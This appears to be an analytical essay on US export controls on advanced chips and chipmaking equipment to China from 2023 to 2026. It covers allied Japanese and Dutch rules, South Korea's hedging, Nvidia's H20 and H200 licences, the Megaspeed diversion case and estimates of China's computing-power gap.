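The record clearly supports Aggarwal and Reddie on retaliation. The word "race" is harder to defend for the period before December 2024, because it implies that each side was responding to the other. The United States tightened its rules in October 2023 mainly because the first version had not stopped Nvidia's redesigned chips or Huawei's new phone, which had a Chinese-made 7-nanometre processor, and there is little sign that it was responding to the Micron ban or the metals licences.

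China also did much less than it could have. Jin and Goh contrast the hundreds of Chinese entities under US sanctions with China's far smaller number of regulatory actions. Moon and Yeon write that Beijing prefers long-term investment in its own technology to tit-for-tat retaliation. CSIS's guide describes the moves of late 2024 as a shift from restraint to active countermeasures, which is closer to the race that Aggarwal and Reddie had called inevitable.

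### Japan and the Netherlands

The American controls on machines would have achieved much less if China could have bought equivalents from Japan's Tokyo Electron or the Dutch company ASML. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines had been off limits to China since 2019, but China could still buy its next-best machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. Chinese factories can use these to make advanced chips by building up a fine pattern from several coarser exposures, though the process is slow and wasteful.

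The three governments reached an outline agreement in January 2023. Japan announced its rules on 31 March, and they took effect on 23 July. They cover 23 types of equipment for cleaning wafers, depositing and etching materials, heat treatment, lithography and inspection. The Dutch government announced its plans in March, and its rules took effect on 1 September. They cover ASML's more capable deep ultraviolet machines, from the NXT:2000i upwards, and some equipment for depositing materials.

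Aggarwal says very little about this. In their 2025 article, Aggarwal and Reddie mention in passing that the United States convinced the Netherlands to join its equipment bans, and that Japan and the European Union were aligning with it on chips. They do not assess how closely the allied rules matched the American ones, or whether the rules were enough.

The allies' controls only partly matched those of the United States. The two governments acted nine and eleven months later, which gave Chinese factories time to stock up, and neither barred its citizens from working for advanced Chinese chip plants. In December 2024, according to CSIS, American allies still had no comparable controls on selling components to Chinese companies that build chipmaking machines. China needs those components to replace foreign machines with its own.

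The United States and the Netherlands also disagreed over older machines. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over some ASML models that the Dutch rules did not cover, if they contained any American parts and were going to advanced Chinese plants. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own export licences for two of these models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

The December 2024 update rewarded governments that cooperated. Commerce exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, from some of its new equipment rules, so their companies could export from home under their own governments' licences. Japan may also have influenced which Chinese companies the United States restricted. Commerce left CXMT, a large buyer of equipment, off the Entity List, and CSIS repeats an unconfirmed report that Japan had argued against listing it.

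On this record, the warning about allies was right but easy to overstate. Japan and the Netherlands protected their companies' sales of parts and older machines, but they also gave up sales of advanced machines in one of their largest markets, which they had little commercial reason to do.

### South Korea between two customers

South Korea had more to lose. Aggarwal and Reddie use it as their main example of a middle power, a country tied to both the United States and China but weaker than either. Moon and Yeon call its position a "sandwich dilemma". In 2021 mainland China and Hong Kong together bought almost 60 per cent of South Korea's chip exports. Samsung made 40 per cent of its flash memory at a plant in Xi'an. SK hynix made half of its DRAM, the working memory in computers, in Wuxi, and 30 per cent of its flash memory in Dalian.

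Those plants depend on American machines, so the United States could cripple them by refusing licences, while China could hurt the same companies by telling customers to buy elsewhere. Moving production out of China would take years, and giving up the sales would cost the companies money they need for research and new plants, including those in the United States. The CHIPS Act's limits on expansion in China put more pressure on firms that took American subsidies.

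Washington eased the problem by exempting the companies' Chinese plants from some of the equipment controls. The South Korean government moved closer to the United States and, after hesitating for fear of Chinese retaliation, joined talks on the "Chip 4", a proposed grouping with Taiwan and Japan. But the talks were about training, research and sharing information, which were unlikely to provoke China. The government also let its companies keep investing in both the United States and China, which Moon and Yeon call "muddling through".

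The political scientist Seungjoo Lee, whose work Aggarwal and Reddie summarise, is more critical of ambiguity. Lee argues that trying to satisfy both powers left South Korea more exposed to coercion, and that the government has since turned to a more active policy of its own. The two accounts are compatible, since a government can take a clearer position while its companies continue to hedge.

South Korea was not among the exempt countries in December 2024 because it had no equipment controls equivalent to the American ones. US officials told CSIS that the exemption was an incentive for South Korea to join the Japanese and Dutch arrangement. But the South Korean government might prefer to stay out, because China has less reason to punish South Korea if American law stops its companies from selling than if Seoul does. The United States could then still get most of what it wants despite South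 Korea's apparent reluctance.

### American companies and foreign reach

Aggarwal and Reddie also expected resistance at home, because American technology companies need the Chinese market. They wrote in 2025 that firms facing lost sales may lobby against a restriction or find ways around it.

Nvidia's general counsel argued publicly that the controls risked helping competitors to build a rival chip industry. After the October 2023 update restricted the A800, the company designed another chip for China, the H20, and at one point told investors that it expected to sell more than a million in 2024, for $12 billion. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, had warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around a threshold, she would control it "the very next day", but the H20 remained legal to export to China throughout 2024.

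Equipment makers expanded production outside the United States and continued to supply China from there. Direct US exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), but these figures exclude sales through other countries. Companies had a strong incentive to look for loopholes. The largest fine ever imposed by the bureau that enforces the controls was $300 million, while CSIS puts China's AI chip market at tens of billions of dollars a year.

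The December 2024 rules extended American law to the machines wherever companies made them, partly to stop production from moving abroad. Aggarwal and Reddie caution that applying a country's laws abroad can make its own market unattractive to foreign firms. They describe this as a general risk, and their example is European Union regulation, not US chip controls.

A company can avoid much of a European data law by leaving the European market, but a foreign chipmaker that leaves the American market still falls under the foreign direct product rule as long as it uses American machines. CSIS argues that the new rules reduce ASML's incentive to leave the Netherlands, since the controls would still apply if it moved. Samsung and TSMC were building plants in the United States, so foreign chipmakers were not generally leaving the American market by the end of 2024. The greater danger for the United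 States is that foreign companies will replace American machines and parts where they can, which would take years to show up in trade figures.

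## Changes in US policy and the evidence on the controls, 2025 to 2026

The chip controls mostly tightened under President Biden. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the US government loosened them in some ways and tightened them in others. By December 2026 it was licensing sales of a powerful Nvidia chip to China and had just restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips in other countries.

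### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the administration banned sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's rules. It reversed the ban in July and began issuing licences in August, after Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. It also restricted exports of chip design software in May and lifted those restrictions in July. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025), a think-tank paper that gives this chronology, says it is unclear whether the government wanted leverage in trade talks, revenue, or a longer American lead.

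The 15 per cent share made the licence work much like an export tax, and the payment did not reduce any danger the H20 posed to national security.

China then blocked imports of the H20. On 8 December 2025, eight months after banning sales of the H20, the administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire attributes the decision partly to a fear that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the new policy as ambiguous and hard to enforce.

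### Chips in Southeast Asia

Since October 2023 the rules had covered companies in any country whose parent was in China. In May 2025 the administration said it would not enforce Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme published that January. According to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), this left companies unsure whether parts of the scheme that repeated older guidance still applied.

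On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever that company is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have had 18 months to buy Nvidia's newest chips without a licence, though Trump officials disputed that the rules ever had such a gap. If they had none, anyone who sold those firms such chips without a licence broke the law.

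A company could also hide its Chinese connections. In November 2026 the press reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was under investigation for supplying Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. In November 2023, three weeks after Commerce extended the rules to Chinese subsidiaries, a newly registered Singapore company took over Megaspeed. Four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, according to press reports cited in McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Megaspeed ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, then won a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba and raised billions of dollars, which it spent on AI chips. Sellers did not apply for licences because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

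Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that he had not known Megaspeed was diverting chips. He did not say how many it had received. The ChinaTechNews commentary *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) puts the value of diverted chips at $10 billion, but the hearings produced no count to check this against.

The government's main response took effect on 19 November. Anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The limit is a combined processing score of 12 million. An Nvidia A100 scores 4,992, so the limit equals about 2,400 of them, or far fewer of Nvidia's newer chips. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a Chinese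 customer's work between sites. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The rule also requires licences for AI chip sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there. The rule makes it harder for Chinese shell companies to order AI chips from TSMC and Samsung. On 23 November Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List.

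Aggarwal and Reddie's view of the United States as a weak state fits this episode better than it fits the CHIPS Act, because a company influenced the department that regulated it and other agencies had to go around that department to act. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Commerce reportedly paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and put off listing Megaspeed for months despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Treasury and the National Security Council then wrote the November rule themselves, as BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) acknowledges.

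Congress may soon limit the president's freedom to reverse course. On 5 December McGuire expected it to pass three measures by the end of the year. One would restrict sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. Another would ban the export of all ASML's immersion lithography machines to China, including the older models that the American and Dutch governments had disagreed about.

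### Aggarwal on acting alone

In his April 2026 interview with Kim, Aggarwal criticised US policymaking but did not mention the Nvidia sales, though the H200 decision had been made four months earlier. He said the United States made a "strategic mistake" when it abandoned the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement among Pacific countries that he sees as partly an attempt to contain China through an institution. China meanwhile joined the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership with Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Aggarwal does not blame Trump alone, because Biden did not rejoin the TPP either.

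Aggarwal thinks the United States no longer has an institutional strategy and now acts alone or with one country at a time. Friend-shoring, which means moving production to trusted countries, has also become harder to plan. The United States has "gone after Canada, Mexico, and Europe", so companies can't be sure which countries count as friends, or whether they will be able to sell their foreign-made goods in the United States. He expects supply chains to split into a North American group and an Asian one centred on China.

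The November rule came seven months later and is a good example of what he meant. Singapore and Malaysia both signed the TPP in 2016, but an American company now needs a licence to sell AI chips to a Singaporean or Malaysian company, because chips have been reaching China through those countries.

The TPP is a weaker example for chips than for trade in general. Of the governments whose cooperation matters most for the chip controls, Japan's had signed it, but those of the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan had not. The agreement also did not set up a common system of export controls. The United States also persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to restrict exports of chipmaking machines in 2023, six years after it left the TPP. Aggarwal told Kim that governments can also make agreements covering a single sector. Such an agreement is probably the better option for chips.

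### What China planned and what the controls caused

In May 2025 Aggarwal and Reddie wrote that China had "doubled down" on making its own chips after the United States restricted its access to advanced chips and lithography machines. They give this as an example of how states respond to a vulnerable supply chain, but do not estimate how much faster China moved.

China's programme is much older than Biden's controls. It set up a national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, in September 2014, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*. FDD (2025), which defends the controls, uses that date to reject the claim that they only encourage China to build its own industry. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* similarly argues that China wanted to stop importing chipmaking equipment long before the United States expanded its controls.

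Although the drive for self-reliance predates the controls, CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that they "clearly accelerated" it. Aggarwal and Reddie's wording is compatible with both positions, since doubling down means increasing an existing commitment.

Huawei is the clearest case of a change that the controls caused. In 2019 it designed what was, on paper, the world's most powerful AI chip, and TSMC made it in Taiwan. Then the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC. McGuire said in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei made no more AI chips until 2024, and the one it made then was substantially worse. Huawei had not given up TSMC for a Chinese factory during five years of the Big Fund, but the controls left it little choice.

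The evidence on equipment is harder to interpret. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Chip War With China Is Failing* reports that China was 13.6 per cent self-sufficient in chipmaking equipment in 2024 and aimed for roughly 50 per cent by 2025. The second figure is a target, and neither shows what the share would have been without controls. Chinese factories had also stockpiled Dutch and Japanese machines before those countries' rules took effect, so at first they had less need for Chinese machines.

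China's refusal of the H20 shows that relaxing the controls may now achieve little. McGuire thinks Beijing was bargaining for better chips, while Rhodium Group says the government is trying to do without American chips so that China's own industry will grow. If Rhodium is right, that effort no longer depends on American restrictions, even if they accelerated it at first. The controls probably affected Chinese companies' purchases more than the government's goals.

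### How far behind China is

The US Commerce Department estimated Huawei's 2025 output of AI chips at 200,000, while people familiar with the company's plans put it at 300,000 or 400,000. Nvidia, whose chips are also better, expected to make four to five million. McGuire estimates that the best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025, and expects the ratio to reach seventeen by the second half of 2027.

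Total computing power depends on the number of chips and how powerful each one is. If Huawei made 400,000 chips and Nvidia 4.5 million, Huawei would have made about 9 per cent as many. If each Huawei chip was also a quarter as powerful, Huawei would have produced about 2 per cent of Nvidia's computing power. McGuire estimates under 3 per cent for 2025, or about 5 per cent if Huawei made twice as many chips. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* puts Huawei's computing power at under 1 per cent of its American competitors' total, assuming Huawei makes 750,000 of its newest chips a year.

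Huawei also lacks the high-bandwidth memory it needs to build more AI chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million AI processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon) in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because the United States had restricted China's access to the memory in December 2024 and Chinese firms were using up their stockpiles.

Huawei's figures overstate what Chinese factories produce. TSMC made nearly three million dies for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls, so an unknown share of the chips counted as Chinese in 2025 used dies made in Taiwan. Huawei also planned for its 2026 chips to be less powerful than its best chip of 2025, which McGuire takes as a possible sign that its Chinese manufacturer was struggling.

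The gap in installed computing power is much smaller than the gap in production. Rhodium Group puts the computing power installed in the United States at roughly six or seven times the total available to Chinese firms. Chinese firms have far more computing power than Huawei's output would account for, probably because much of it comes from foreign chips that they bought legally, smuggled in or rented abroad. The November rule targets the chips rented abroad.

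### Delay or a lasting lead

McGuire concludes from these numbers that the controls work. China has caught up in many industries, but in this one it has to do so without the machines its competitors use, which he calls the most complicated ever made. He calculates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would produce less than half of Nvidia's computing power. He argues that the H200 decision gives away much of this advantage. In a hypothetical scenario where China bought three million H200s in 2026, the chips would provide more computing power than China could make for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

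McGuire worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, so he is judging a policy he helped to run. His comparison is hard to dismiss as wishful thinking because it relies on Huawei's own published figures, but it extends only to 2027.

Charles Wessner, an adviser at CSIS, told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that Chinese firms had made substantial progress in equipment and materials, and that controls may in some cases speed up the development of substitutes (Wessner (2026), in *Computing Power and Competition*). In September, Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concluded that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead. He would keep targeted restrictions and combine them with sustained investment in American innovation.

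Rhodium Group's scenarios help to show where the two men differ. They give the American total as a multiple of the computing power available to Chinese firms:

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China, including rented access through US cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement and no H200 licences | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

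If the American total were the same in both rows, strict enforcement would leave Chinese firms with about 40 per cent less computing power in 2027 (7 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.58). By 2030 the growth of Chinese production matters at least as much as enforcement.

Rhodium varies enforcement and Chinese production separately, but Aggarwal and Reddie's point about doubling down implies that enforcement may affect production. If strict enforcement pushed China from slow growth to fast growth, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as under a looser policy with slow Chinese growth. The United States would have gained only a wider lead in the years before 2030, which would be Wessner's delay without a lasting lead. If China's growth depends mostly on machines it can't buy or copy, as McGuire believes, strict enforcement is clearly the better policy.

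The value of a few years' delay depends partly on how AI develops. Rhodium describes a dispute over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. A temporary lead in computing power could be enough if that process soon gives the leader a decisive advantage, but China has time to catch up if the effects come gradually. Aggarwal does not address this question with Kim, and discusses AI mainly as a threat to white-collar jobs.

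### What the controls cost

Before the 2022 rules, China provided an estimated 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to RealClearWorld's *The Limits of U.S. Export Controls on China* (2025). By late 2025 Nvidia could barely meet American demand, so it could sell chips in the US that it couldn't sell in China. The lost Chinese sales will cost Nvidia more if the AI boom slows.

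Qualcomm had no such boom to offset its losses. It lost sales of 60 million phone chip sets in 2024 after Huawei replaced them with its own, according to the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls*. The same paper cites a business estimate that losing the whole Chinese market would reduce American companies' sales by $83 billion a year and eliminate 124,000 jobs. That worst case has not happened. Even Micron still sells chips in China despite the partial ban.

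Lost sales can also reduce research. If a company spends 20 per cent of its revenue on research and loses $5 billion in sales, keeping the same ratio means cutting research by $1 billion. CSIS warned in 2024 that this could weaken American equipment makers, though they have replaced some of their lost exports with sales from factories abroad. The risk is plausible, but forecasts of lower research spending are much easier to find than evidence of actual cuts.

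Licensing delays are another drawback of the controls. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council, in which 82 per cent of members waiting for licences said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to take the order. The council represents companies that want to sell to China, and a competitor that was ready to take an order did not necessarily win it. Still, a control achieves little if the buyer can get the same product elsewhere. In *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, Castro (2026) makes a related argument for targeted enforcement, saying that sweeping new restrictions could weaken American chip companies and help their Chinese competitors.

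The most sudden harm came from China's 2025 controls on rare earth magnets, which car makers need for motors and many smaller parts. McGuire told ChinaTalk that American car companies had warned they would soon have to shut down. The chip controls were only partly responsible, because China acted after Trump had raised tariffs on its goods to extreme levels in April. In an article published the next month, Aggarwal and Reddie identify rare earths as a Western weakness and argue that, in general, a side that can withstand cutting ties can coerce one that can't.

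McGuire thinks the United States had more leverage than China and failed to use it. Many cars from BYD, China's largest electric car maker, use advanced chips that China can't make in quantity, so Washington could have threatened BYD with the same kind of shutdown. But such a threat works only if China believes the United States will carry it out, and Rhodium Group now expects fear of Chinese retaliation to help keep the United States from committing fully to strict controls.
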